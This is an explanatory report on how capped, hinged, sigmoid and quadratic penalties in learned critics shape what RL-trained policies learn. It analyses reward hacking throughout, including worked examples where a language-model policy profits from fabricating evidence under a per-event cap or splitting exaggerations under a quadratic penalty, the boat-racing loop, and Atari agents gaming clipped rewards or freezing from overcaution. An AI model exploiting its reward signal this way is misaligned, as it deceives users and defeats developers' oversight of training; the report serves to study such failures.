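# Bounded and Unbounded Penalties in Learned Critics, and How Policies Exploit Them

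## Learned critics, rewards and what it means for a signal to saturate

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by letting it act, scoring what it does and making well-scored behaviour more likely. In older applications, the score came from a hand-written rule, such as the points system in a video game. Developers of language models often use a second trained model to produce the score instead, because nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer helpful. This second model is called a learned critic, and its score serves as the reward or penalty for the model being trained.

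Learned critics make mistakes, especially on outputs unlike their training data, and their most extreme scores are often the least trustworthy. Developers therefore cap the scores, squash them into a fixed range or ignore violations below a threshold. These limits protect training from a few wildly wrong scores, but they can also mean that past some point the penalty stops increasing as behaviour gets worse.

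### The policy, its reward and two kinds of critic

The model being trained is the policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability depending on the situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the room temperature, the action is switching the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 while the room stays within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. For a language model, the situation is a prompt $x$, the action is usually the whole response $y$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces $y$ given $x$. A penalty is a negative term in the reward. Training uses the sum of the terms, so a response with 3 points and a penalty of 1 is treated the same as one with 2 points and no penalty.

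Several kinds of trained model can supply the score. A reward model learns from pairs of responses that people or AI systems have compared. Outcome and process reward models estimate the probability that a final answer or a single reasoning step, respectively, is correct, so their scores already lie between 0 and 1. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds the AI judge, a language model that grades or ranks responses directly. A classifier that flags toxic text can also supply the score.

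The word "critic" has another meaning in RL. Many algorithms train a value network alongside the policy to predict how much reward is still to come from a given point in the response. RL papers, including *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), usually call that network the critic. In this report, a learned critic supplies the score itself, while a value network only forecasts it. In the standard recipe, developers finish training the learned critic before RL begins, whereas the value network's targets shift whenever the policy does. The value network's forecast helps compute the advantage, which is how much better an output scored than expected. An output that scores 5 when the expected score is 4 has an advantage of 1.

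### From preferences to a score

Of all these critics, the reward model raises the question of limits most sharply, because its scores have no natural end. The usual way to train one, as Lambert sets out, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives each response $i$ a score $r_i$ and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring $i$ to $j$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

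The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a preference probability of 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4.6 gives 99%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so a score of 7 means little by itself. Near 100%, a small increase in probability requires a large increase in the lead. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 2.3 points, and going on to 99.99% takes 2.3 more. A human reader would hardly notice either step, yet each takes as many points as going from 50% to 91%.

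Developers rarely let a policy chase such a score freely. They subtract a term for how far it has moved from a reference model, typically a frozen copy from before RL. The usual measure is the KL divergence between two probability distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree, and it grows when $P$ puts a lot of probability on outputs that are rare under $Q$. With the policy as $P$ and the reference model as $Q$, the objective is the average score minus $\beta$ times the divergence, where the developer chooses $\beta$. The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the output's score, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A score difference of $d$ between two outputs therefore multiplies the ratio of their reference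 probabilities by $e^{d/\beta}$.

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) compare two responses, one that beats a reference response 99% of the time and another that beats it 99.9% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, training on the raw score shifts the odds between them by a factor of ten in favour of the second. Applying a log-sigmoid to the score first reduces that factor to 1.01. They doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, and if it can't, the factor of ten mostly amplifies noise.

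### How saturation reaches the policy

A signal saturates when it flattens, so that further change in behaviour hardly moves the score. Anyone who knows neural networks may expect the effect to travel through the critic's slope, since a flat sigmoid blocks the derivatives that pass through it. In RL for language models this usually does not happen, because no derivative passes through the critic. The update follows the policy gradient:

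$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $J$ for the average reward and $A$ for the advantage. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters so that $y$ becomes more likely. The advantage sets the size of the step, and its sign determines whether the step makes $y$ more or less likely. The update uses only the value of the critic's score. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) points out that the score need not be differentiable, or even continuous, and that the estimate ignores the score's local shape. The alternative, which *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) calls the pathwise derivative, needs the score's slope.

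One exception is the method in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) for steering diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions in a text over several rounds. The reward model receives a differentiable stand-in for the words, and gradients flow from its score back to the language model's word probabilities, so a flat critic blocks the signal directly.

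Saturation usually acts by shrinking the score differences between the outputs that the policy samples. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) shows that the policy gradient is the covariance between an output's score and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. If every sampled output gets the same score, the covariance is zero, whether that score is high or low. A sigmoid, for example, maps raw scores of 0 and 1 to values 0.23 apart, but it maps raw scores of 6 and 7 to values 0.0016 apart, a difference about 150 times smaller.

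Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low reward variance slows training. Reward variance is the spread of scores over the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce, and it equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled outputs. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold. This bound holds however accurately the reward model ranks responses, so a sigmoid that shrinks the variance can slow training even though it preserves the ranking. The proof assumes exact gradients and vanishingly small steps, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with it.

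As Razin and colleagues note, however, multiplying all scores by the same factor changes their variance without separating good outputs from bad ones any better, and practitioners commonly normalise such differences away. Saturation differs from scaling because it is uneven. It removes differences on the flat part of the curve and keeps them on the steep part, so it changes which differences the policy learns from.

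Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) computes advantages with a value network and takes several update steps on each batch of outputs. It stops reinforcing an output once its probability has changed by a set amount since the start of the batch.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the value network and compares several responses to the same prompt with each other. For a group of $G$ responses with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$ from a learned critic, *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) gives the advantage as

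$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's scores and $s$ their standard deviation.

The division by $s$ partly undoes saturation. Suppose four responses score 6, 7, 8 and 9. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A sigmoid squeezes the same scores into the range from 0.9975 to 0.9999, but the advantages are still about as large, at −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. Under GRPO, a hard limit such as cutting the scores off at 5 removes the signal, because all four responses tie. A soft limit such as the sigmoid changes the relative sizes of the advantages and amplifies any noise in the third decimal place of the scores. Lambert also describes Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division and so leaves the shrinkage in place.

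### Six shapes

Most limits in use can be described by a few curves. Let $x$ be a response's score minus the score of some reference or threshold, so $x$ is negative when the response scores lower. Training then uses $f(x)$ in place of $x$, where $f$ is one of these curves.

| Shape | $f(x)$ | Slope | $x=-10$ | $-4$ | $-1$ | $0$ | $1$ | $4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x$ | 1 everywhere | −10 | −4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
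| Clipped at ±2 | $\min(2, \max(-2, x))$ | 1 between the limits, 0 outside | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hinge | $\min(0, x)$ | 1 below zero, 0 above | −10 | −4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | $\sigma(x)$ | $\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$, at most 0.25 | 0.00005 | 0.018 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log \sigma(x)$ | $1-\sigma(x)$: near 1 far below zero, near 0 far above | −10.00 | −4.02 | −1.31 | −0.69 | −0.31 | −0.02 |
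| Quadratic | $-\min(0, x)^2$ | $-2x$ below zero, 0 above | −100 | −16 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the −4 and −10 columns is the extra penalty for making a bad response much worse. It is 6 points on the linear and hinge curves, almost 6 on the log-sigmoid, 84 on the quadratic, 0.018 on the sigmoid and zero on the clipped curve.

The log-sigmoid is in effect a smooth hinge. Wang and colleagues describe it as linear below the reference value and rapidly flattening above it, so it saturates for good responses and has no lower bound for bad ones. A signal can also be bounded without saturating. Min-max rescaling, one of the methods Fu and colleagues compare, maps the lowest score so far to 0 and the highest to 1, and is linear in between.

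The shape of a penalty matters even for a rule as ordinary as a length limit. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, a method that gives zero reward to any response over a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments that language models write in), so a response one token over the limit is penalized as much as one a thousand tokens over. DAPO, another training method in their survey, starts its penalty at a length threshold and raises it with the overrun, much as a hinge does.

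### What the limit applies to, and where it sits

"Clipping" can refer to three separate operations, two of which appear in the PPO experiments of Fu and colleagues. The first is a ceiling on the reward, such as $\min(r, 5.0)$, which limits how much the policy can gain from a high reward-model score. The second is a cap on the penalty, which limits how much the policy can lose. The experiments do not cap their KL penalty. Each token contributes to it in proportion to $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which grows without limit as the reference model's probability for that token approaches zero. The third is PPO's own clipping, which restrains how far one batch of data pushes the policy. It bounds neither the reward nor the penalty, and over many batches the policy can still move far toward higher scores.

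Normalisation can also impose a bound that the reward itself doesn't have. Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight, seven responses score 0 and one incurs a penalty of 10. Its advantage is −2.65. If the penalty is 1,000 instead, the advantage is still −2.65, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. The formula limits every advantage in a group of $G$ responses to at most $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size, so even an unbounded penalty has a bounded effect on the policy. If all eight responses commit the same violation and incur the same penalty, the penalty drops out, since it lowers the mean by as much as each score.

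A designer can also choose the level at which to apply a bound. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes rewards for a whole response, for each reasoning step and for each token, and a bound can apply to any of these. A per-event cap limits the penalty for one violation, while a total cap limits the summed penalty for a response or an episode. Consider a response with three violations of severity 1, 1 and 8. Under a per-event cap of 2, the penalty is 4, and every further violation still adds to it. Under a total cap of 2, the penalty is 2. The two minor violations alone would reach that cap, so the serious one adds no penalty.

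A bound can also depend on a whole batch, or on statistics that the program updates during training. Fu and colleagues test a rule that clips each score to within one standard deviation of the mean. If the mean shifts as the policy changes, the limits shift too, so a score that is left unclipped early in training may be clipped later.

### Reward hacking

Developers impose many of these limits to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy raises its training score without improving what the score should measure, or while harming it. Yang and colleagues describe a well-known case from a boat-racing game. The agent earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning, and it learned to circle in a small area collecting the same items without finishing the race. A cap on the total reward from items might have removed the incentive to keep collecting them, but a cap on the reward per item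 would not have.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to compression. A critic reduces a many-sided goal to one number, so very different behaviours, such as giving a valid proof and fabricating an argument, can get the same score. Limiting a penalty creates more ties. Violations beyond a cap all receive the same penalty, however severe, and violations below a hinge's threshold receive none. Since training works on the sum of rewards and penalties, whatever else earns points then decides between the tied behaviours. A limit that keeps a policy from exploiting the critic's extreme scores may therefore give it something else to exploit. Under what conditions does a bounded penalty lead a policy to accept many small violations, or a few large ones, in return for gains elsewhere?

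## How the shape of a penalty decides which violations pay

Training makes a violation more likely when the violation adds more to the reward than to the penalty. If a policy can break a rule to varying degrees, the same comparison applies to each additional unit of violation. The slope of the penalty therefore matters as well as its maximum, because a penalty can be very large in total and still not increase with the next unit.

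### Five penalties for ten units of violation

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for every unit by which an answer overstates its evidence. A second learned critic finds each overstatement, rates its severity $v$ and subtracts a penalty. An honest answer receives neither the bonus nor the penalty. A policy that overstates by 10 units in total gains 5 points before penalties, whether it fabricates a single result of severity 10 or makes ten mild exaggerations of severity 1.

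| Penalty | One violation of 10: penalty | Net | Ten violations of 1: penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $v$ | 10 | −5 | 10 | −5 |
| Per-event cap, $\min(v, 3)$ | 3 | +2 | 10 | −5 |
| Quadratic, $v^2/2$ | 50 | −45 | 5 | 0 |
| Hinge, $\max(0, v-1)$ | 9 | −4 | 0 | +5 |
| Total cap of 3 on the summed severity | 3 | +2 | 3 | +2 |

Under the linear penalty, neither plan yields a net gain, since every unit earns a reward of 0.5 and incurs a penalty of 1. The per-event cap deters the ten exaggerations just as well, but the fabrication now yields a net gain. The hinge deters the fabrication but not the exaggerations, which incur no penalty because each is exactly at the hinge's threshold.

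The quadratic penalty is the harshest of the five for the fabrication, but the policy can reduce the penalty for exaggeration by splitting it into smaller violations. The ten exaggerations net zero. Twenty of severity 0.5 incur a total penalty of 2.5 and net +2.5, and a hundred of severity 0.1 incur 0.5 and net +4.5. If the policy can divide the violation without limit, the total penalty approaches zero.

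With the total cap, the first 3 units in an answer incur the full penalty, and further units add nothing to it. Ten units net 2 points and twenty net 7, however the policy divides them within the answer. Spreading units across answers raises the total penalty: ten answers with one unit each incur a penalty of 10, while one answer with ten units incurs 3. The policy therefore minimizes the penalty by keeping most answers clean and concentrating the violations in a few.

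Both caps also create a trough, where net reward falls and then rises as severity increases. Under the per-event cap, each unit of severity up to 3 loses half a point, and each unit after that gains half a point. A violation of severity 3 nets −1.5, one of severity 6 breaks even, and anything more severe gains. A policy that produces nothing worse than severity 4 gets pushed back toward honesty, so the cap appears to work, and tests on mild violations would not reveal the problem. This can last until the policy happens to produce something past the break-even point, because the policy gradient learns only from outputs the policy samples.

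### Bundling and splitting

The table reflects a general rule. A penalty whose slope falls as the violation grows (a concave penalty) makes one large violation cheaper than several small ones with the same total. A penalty whose slope rises (a convex penalty) makes the small ones cheaper. The proof takes a few lines. Let $f$ be a concave penalty with $f(0)=0$, and let $a$ and $b$ be two violations. A concave curve never runs below the straight line between two of its points. Applying this to the line from zero to $a+b$ gives

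$$f(a) \ge \frac{a}{a+b}\,f(a+b), \qquad f(b) \ge \frac{b}{a+b}\,f(a+b).$$

Adding the two inequalities gives

$$f(a)+f(b) \ge f(a+b),$$

so the bundle costs no more than its parts. For a convex penalty both inequalities turn round, and splitting costs no more than bundling. Only a linear penalty is indifferent to every division.

The per-event cap is concave, and so is a fixed penalty for every crash regardless of severity. The quadratic and the hinge are convex. A sigmoid is convex up to its midpoint and concave beyond it, so the rule does not cover it. For such mixed shapes, we can use the average penalty per unit, $f(v)/v$. If each unit of violation adds a constant gain $g$, the policy benefits from a violation of size $v$ exactly when $f(v)/v < g$. For example, suppose the penalty is a capped hinge, $\min(\max(0, v-1), 3)$, and the gain is 0.5, as in the earlier example. The policy benefits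 from violations below 2, because most of their size falls under the threshold, and from violations above 6, because of the cap. It loses from violations between 2 and 6. A designer may have good reasons to add both a tolerance for small violations and a cap for outliers, but together they let the policy exploit both small and large violations.

The rule rests on two assumptions. The first is that the gain depends only on the total amount of violation. This often fails. For example, one fabricated proof may earn full marks when ten small exaggerations earn none for the same total violation. The second is that the critic can separate one event from the next. If it can't, a policy under a per-event cap can lower its penalty by packing several violations into a sentence that the critic counts once.

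The same effect occurs when statisticians fit a model to data, with the model's errors playing the role of violations. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe fit the same system of 100 equations in 30 unknowns under four penalties and get four different distributions of error. One penalty is a hinge that ignores errors below 0.5. Another is a log-barrier that rises to infinity as an error approaches 1, so no error can reach 1.

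Capped penalties are common in this field because they make a fit robust to outliers. Barratt, Angeris and Boyd (2019), in *Minimizing a Sum of Clipped Convex Functions*, generated 20 points close to a straight line and flipped the sign of five of them. Ordinary least squares gave a badly tilted line. So did the Huber penalty, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Its slope doesn't fall to zero as errors grow, so the flipped points still influenced the fit. When each squared error was capped at 0.5, those points had almost no effect on the line. In a second test, on classification, the capped fit let the loss grow large for some points, while the uncapped fit kept it fairly small for all of them.

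Capping the error terms helps when fitting data, because the points that the fit gives up on are mostly bad data. When the capped terms are penalties for harmful behaviour, training gives up on the worst violations. Barratt and colleagues show that the capped problem is also NP-hard. Their exhaustive method solves $2^m$ separate problems for $m$ terms, one for each choice of which terms to abandon. A training run ends at whichever solution it finds, so two runs with the same capped penalties could end up tolerating different violations.

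### How steep a penalty has to be

Bundling and splitting are ways a policy can divide a given amount of violation. A designer also wants to know how much violation remains in total and whether a finite penalty can bring it to zero.

Let $G(v)$ be the highest reward the policy can reach when its total violation is $v$, and suppose that extra violation brings diminishing returns, so that $G$ is concave. Its slope at zero, $\lambda = G'(0)$, is the constraint's shadow price, the reward the policy would gain per unit if the designer relaxed the limit slightly. Now place a hinge exactly at the limit, so that it charges $w$ for every unit of violation. Because $G$ is concave, it lies below its tangent at zero, and

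$$G(v) - wv \;\le\; G(0) + \lambda v - wv \;=\; G(0) - (w-\lambda)\,v.$$

If $w$ is larger than $\lambda$, the right-hand side is below $G(0)$ for every positive $v$, so the best policy doesn't violate the limit. Optimisation theorists call such a penalty exact.

A quadratic penalty $cv^2$ cannot do this. Its slope at zero is zero, while the gain has slope $\lambda$, so the first sliver of violation always pays. The policy goes on until the two slopes meet, at $\lambda = 2cv$, which leaves a violation of about

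$$v \approx \frac{\lambda}{2c}.$$

With a shadow price of 0.5, a penalty weight of 0.5 leaves a violation of 0.5 units, a weight of 5 leaves 0.05, and a weight of 50 leaves 0.005, but no finite weight reduces the violation to zero.

This is consistent with the table, where the hinge did worst on small violations. That hinge had its threshold at severity 1, above the point where overstatement begins, and it applied to each event separately. An exact penalty removes only violations beyond its threshold, so the policy can repeat smaller ones any number of times without being penalized.

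Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, traces exact penalization to papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* illustrates it by minimizing $x$ subject to $x \ge 1$, a problem whose shadow price is 1. A hinge penalty with any weight above 1 puts the minimum exactly at $x=1$, but with any weight below 1 the total keeps falling as $x$ falls, so minimizing it drives $x$ toward minus infinity. A quadratic penalty of weight $c$ puts the minimum $1/(2c)$ below the limit.

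A hinge penalty prevents all violations when its weight is slightly above the shadow price, but in this example it restrains nothing when the weight is slightly below. A quadratic penalty always allows some violation, but a weight that is 10% too low leaves only about 11% more than intended. A designer who can't estimate the shadow price well might reasonably prefer the quadratic.

The proof also depends on diminishing returns. The mathematician Tadeusz Antczak proves for convex problems that, once the weight exceeds the largest shadow price, the penalised problem and the original have the same solutions. Without convexity, *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* guarantees only a local optimum, a point better than those near it. In one of the chapter's examples, the gains accelerate. The reward is $5x^2$ and the limit is $x=1$, so an overshoot of $v$ earns $10v + 5v^2$, with a shadow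 price of 10. A hinge of weight 20 outweighs the gain from any overshoot below 2, but beyond 2 the gain is larger. No finite weight can deter every overshoot, because a parabola eventually rises above any straight line. A quadratic penalty of weight 10 prevents large overshoots but leaves one of size 1. Adding the two penalties removes the overshoot entirely, because the hinge outweighs the gain from small overshoots and the quadratic outweighs the gain from large ones.

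Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exact penalty to RL. Their method, P3O, puts a hinge penalty on the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds a set limit. They prove that any weight at or above the largest shadow price gives the same best policies as the hard constraint. The proof covers an idealised objective, which the practical algorithm estimates from the previous policy's data, and the worst-case error of that estimate grows in proportion to the weight. The weight must therefore be large enough to enforce the limit without being so large that it degrades the updates. Nobody knows the shadow price in advance, and it can shift as the policy improves. Zhang and colleagues either raise the weight step by step up to a maximum or normalise the advantages so that one fixed weight works across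 tasks. *CSPO* (2026), a later method for the same problem, also warns that large coefficients can make the gradient noisier and the policy overly cautious.

P3O constrains the average cost, so a policy can still bundle its violations into a few episodes. A policy meets an average cost limit of 0.5 per episode if every episode has a cost of 0.5, or if 99 out of 100 episodes have zero cost and the other has a cost of 50. The hinge penalty is exact in both cases, so a designer who wants to rule out the second has to apply the limit to each episode.

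The penalty's shape on the safe side of the limit also matters. Some penalties keep a slope there, which gives the policy a small bonus for being safer than required. According to *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), if that slope is constant, the bonus keeps growing, so the policy retreats deep into the safe region and may never reach its goal. The paper proposes an exponential curve that flattens out on the safe side, so that the total bonus can't exceed a fixed amount $\alpha$. Saturation is useful here because it limits a reward for caution that the designer wants to keep small.

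### Marginal deterrence

Economists who study crime reached the bundling argument decades earlier. Expected punishment is the probability of conviction times the sentence, so a government can save money by catching fewer people and sentencing them more harshly. But if every sentence is as high as possible, offenders have no reason to prefer the lesser crime, as Stigler (1974) argues in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an essay first published in 1970. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, the thief may as well take 5,000. Economists call the restraining effect of extra punishment for a larger crime marginal deterrence. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* likewise distinguishes between deterring people altogether and influencing which harmful act the undeterred choose. A capped penalty can deter some people altogether and still fail to steer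 the rest toward less harmful acts.

Stigler adds a reason for bundling that doesn't depend on the shape of the penalty. If each offence carries a probability $p$ of detection, the chance of at least one conviction in $n$ offences is $1-(1-p)^n$, so rare, large crimes are safer for the criminal than frequent, small ones. Suppose a critic catches one violation in ten and cancels a response's whole reward when it catches any. A response with one violation keeps its reward 90% of the time, and a response with ten keeps it 35%. Even this veto makes a single large violation more attractive than ten small ones, unless the critic detects large violations more reliably.

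There is also an economic case for something like a hinge. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, find that for less harmful acts the penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that a range of very minor acts should be legal. Their result depends on enforcement costs, and the analogy is weak here because a developer needs no extra resources to subtract a larger number from a reward. Developers have a different reason to tolerate minor violations, which is that a critic's small penalties may be mostly noise.

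*Marginal Deterrence at Work* uses 50 years of data on US prison inmates and finds that sentences rise with the seriousness of the offence.

### Diminishing gains and steepening losses

If a flat penalty invites large violations, a designer can make losses steepen instead, and can also make gains flatten, so that success on one objective buys less and less tolerance for failure on another. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested several curves of this kind. Maximin is the rule of choosing the action whose worst-scoring objective comes out highest. Their soft version passes each objective's score $x$ through a concave curve and adds up the results, so that a bad score on one objective weighs heavily without deciding everything. The curve that did best in their tests, which they call SFELLA, is

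$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & x \le 0. \end{cases}$$

An alternative called ELA uses $1-e^{-x}$ on both sides. The two treat losses identically, and neither puts a bound on them. They differ on gains: the logarithm grows slowly without end, while ELA's gains can never add up to more than 1. The formulas give the gain on one objective that would make up for a loss on another:

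| Loss on one objective | Gain needed under SFELLA | Gain needed under ELA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 4.6 | no gain is enough |
| 2 | 594 | no gain is enough |
| 3 | 194 million | no gain is enough |

ELA's cut-off is a loss of $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), above which the loss outweighs the most that any single gain can be worth. Bounding gains while leaving penalties unbounded therefore comes close to vetoing large losses. SFELLA has no strict cut-off, but for a loss of 3 this difference doesn't matter in practice.

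However, both curves penalize small losses almost one for one, so the splitting problem returns. Under either curve, a loss of 1 on a single objective incurs a penalty of 1.72, while a loss of 0.1 on each of ten objectives incurs a total penalty of 1.05. Smith and colleagues want losses spread out this way because they aim to balance objectives against each other. They also apply the curve to the agent's expected total on each objective rather than to separate events, so splitting a violation into pieces within an episode gains nothing. But an expected total can hide a rare disaster, because a 1% chance of losing 10 enters the formula as a loss of 0.1.

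The tests used small grid worlds in which an agent earned points for finishing a task quickly and had a second, safety objective of leaving its surroundings undisturbed. They mainly compared SFELLA with a thresholded method that secures a minimum on the safety objective before pursuing the task. A performance score hidden from the agents subtracted points for damage. In a task where an agent carrying two bottles may drop and break one, SFELLA averaged 6.54 over 5,000 training episodes, compared with 1.81 for the thresholded method. Both scored 36 by the end, so SFELLA's advantage was that it learned faster and made fewer mistakes during training. SFELLA also learned slightly faster in two of the other three tasks.

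SFELLA failed in the fourth environment, Sokoban, where a box blocks the way and the quickest solution pushes it into a corner from which the agent can't retrieve it. The thresholded method learned the careful route and scored 40 after training, while SFELLA averaged 4.36. Multiplying the safety signal by ten raised SFELLA's score to 40. A plain sum of the two objectives scored −4 at both the original scale and ten times that scale, and reached 40 only at a hundred times. This pattern fits the exact-penalty argument, in which a linear penalty has no visible effect until its weight exceeds the value of the violation, and then prevents the violation completely. SFELLA's curve lowered the weight needed, but the weight still had to be set correctly.

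In another experiment, Smith and colleagues measured the effect of flat stretches by rounding the safety score before applying the curve, which turns a smooth slope into steps. In the breakable-bottle task, rounding to the nearest 0.01 left SFELLA's training average at 6.6. Rounding to the nearest 100, which makes nearly every safety score zero, cut it to 1.4, about the same as the plain sum.

A test with food, drink and gold compared bounded and unbounded gains. Staying on the gold tile used up food and drink, and the experimenters raised the value of gold from 0.1 to 1.6 per step. As the value rose, an agent with bounded gains, whose curve differs from ELA's only by a constant, visited the gold tile more often until gold was worth about 0.4, then less often, because it soon had as much gold as could affect its score. SFELLA, whose gains are unbounded, kept responding to the increases, and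 at the highest value it collected close to 100 units of gold per 1,000 steps while giving up only about 2 units of food and drink. This is an improvement if food and drink stand for ordinary resources, since the bounded agent misses gold it could have gained for a small loss, but if they stand for safety, SFELLA has accepted a small violation because the reward increased.

The main objection to penalizing losses steeply is that it can leave an agent unable to act. With enough objectives, almost any action does badly on at least one. Suppose an action gains 1 on each of nine objectives and loses 2 on a tenth. A plain sum gives +7. Under SFELLA, the nine gains add 6.24 and the loss subtracts 6.39, so the total is −0.15 and the agent does better by doing nothing. Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis. They observed it with the thresholded method, where early in training an agent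 holding two bottles would neither put one down nor risk walking on.

Their results also show a milder problem with SFELLA. In a version of the bottle task where the agent can pick dropped bottles up again, multiplying the safety signal by 100 lowered SFELLA's score after training from 43.6 to 39.4, while the plain sum's score stayed at about 43.6. Under the steeper penalty, the SFELLA agent gave up too much to avoid a mistake it could have corrected. Agents trained with very large penalties show stronger forms of this avoidance.

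A hard constraint can also paralyze an agent. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes filtering out inadmissible actions before comparing the rest, so that no gain can compensate for a violation, but the agent has nothing to choose from if no action passes the filter. Smith and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a human overseer when the curved sum rejects an action that a plain sum would have chosen and no other usable plan remains. The agent would therefore ask about the action with nine gains and one loss if it had no alternative.

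## Reward clipping in game-playing agents

Capped rewards were standard in game-playing agents years before developers trained language models with RL. A DeepMind team that included Wierstra and Riedmiller (2013) built the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned seven Atari games from screen pixels. DQN trains a value network to predict the future reward of each available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction. The reward was the change in the game's score, so these experiments show what a cap does when no learned critic adds errors to the reward.

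A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. The DQN team clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that one learning rate would work for all the games. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) reports that in a multi-layer network trained on squared errors, updates to the lower layers grow with the square of the target's size, so scores a thousand times larger can produce updates a million times larger. The DQN team acknowledged that, with clipping, the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

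The 2015 version of DQN also clipped the learning error, which is the gap between the value network's prediction and its target. The target is the reward just received plus the predicted value of the next state, discounted because it lies in the future. If an action always earns 1,600 points and ends the game, reward clipping changes the target to 1, and the prediction converges to 1. Error clipping limits only how far each update moves the prediction, so the target stays at 1,600 and the prediction still reaches it after enough updates.

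When rewards are random, reward clipping and error clipping can have similar effects. Suppose an action earns 100 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 10. Under error clipping, each success raises the prediction no more than an error of one point would, so the prediction settles at 0.11. Under reward clipping alone, it settles at 0.10. Error clipping is equivalent to training with the Huber penalty, which limits the influence of outliers, and the agent's only rewards in this example are outliers.

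### From points to counts

When every nonzero reward is at least 1 in size, the sum of the clipped rewards is a count:

$$\sum_t \min(1, \max(-1, r_t)) = N_+ - N_-$$

Here $N_+$ is the number of gains in the episode and $N_-$ is the number of losses. The agent maximises how often it scores, regardless of how many points it gets. In Ms. Pac-Man, van Hasselt and colleagues list a pellet as worth 25 points and a ghost as worth 100 or more. A ghost is worth at least four pellets to a human player but only one to the clipped agent, so the agent has no reason to chase it.

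Clipping affects losses in the same way. A loss of 100 points counts as −1, so an agent that loses 100 points and then gains 1 point twice receives a total reward of +1, although its real score has fallen by 98. Because each event is clipped separately, a single loss of 100 points also lowers the total reward less than two losses of 1 point. Clipping thus favours splitting gains into many small ones and combining losses into a few large ones.

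Most of the evidence from Atari concerns gains. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports that an agent trained on Bowling with clipped rewards learned to avoid strikes and spares and knock the pins down one by one. Ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1.

A bounded penalty can still be large enough to stop an agent from playing. Toromanoff and colleagues describe this in Tennis and Pitfall, where random exploration brings far more negative reward than positive, so agents learn to do nothing and, in Tennis, don't even serve.

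Their experiments also showed that clipping can limit the effect of false rewards. In Asterix, the emulator's score counter rolls over at a million points, which sends the agent a false reward of −1,000,000. Clipping reduced this penalty to −1, and the agent played almost perfectly even though its reported scores fluctuated. Developers cap the scores of language-model reward models for a similar reason.

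### Removing the clip

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to keep the single learning rate without changing the goal. Their method, Pop-Art, tracks the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the value network's targets and trains the network on

$$\tilde{Y} = \frac{Y-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

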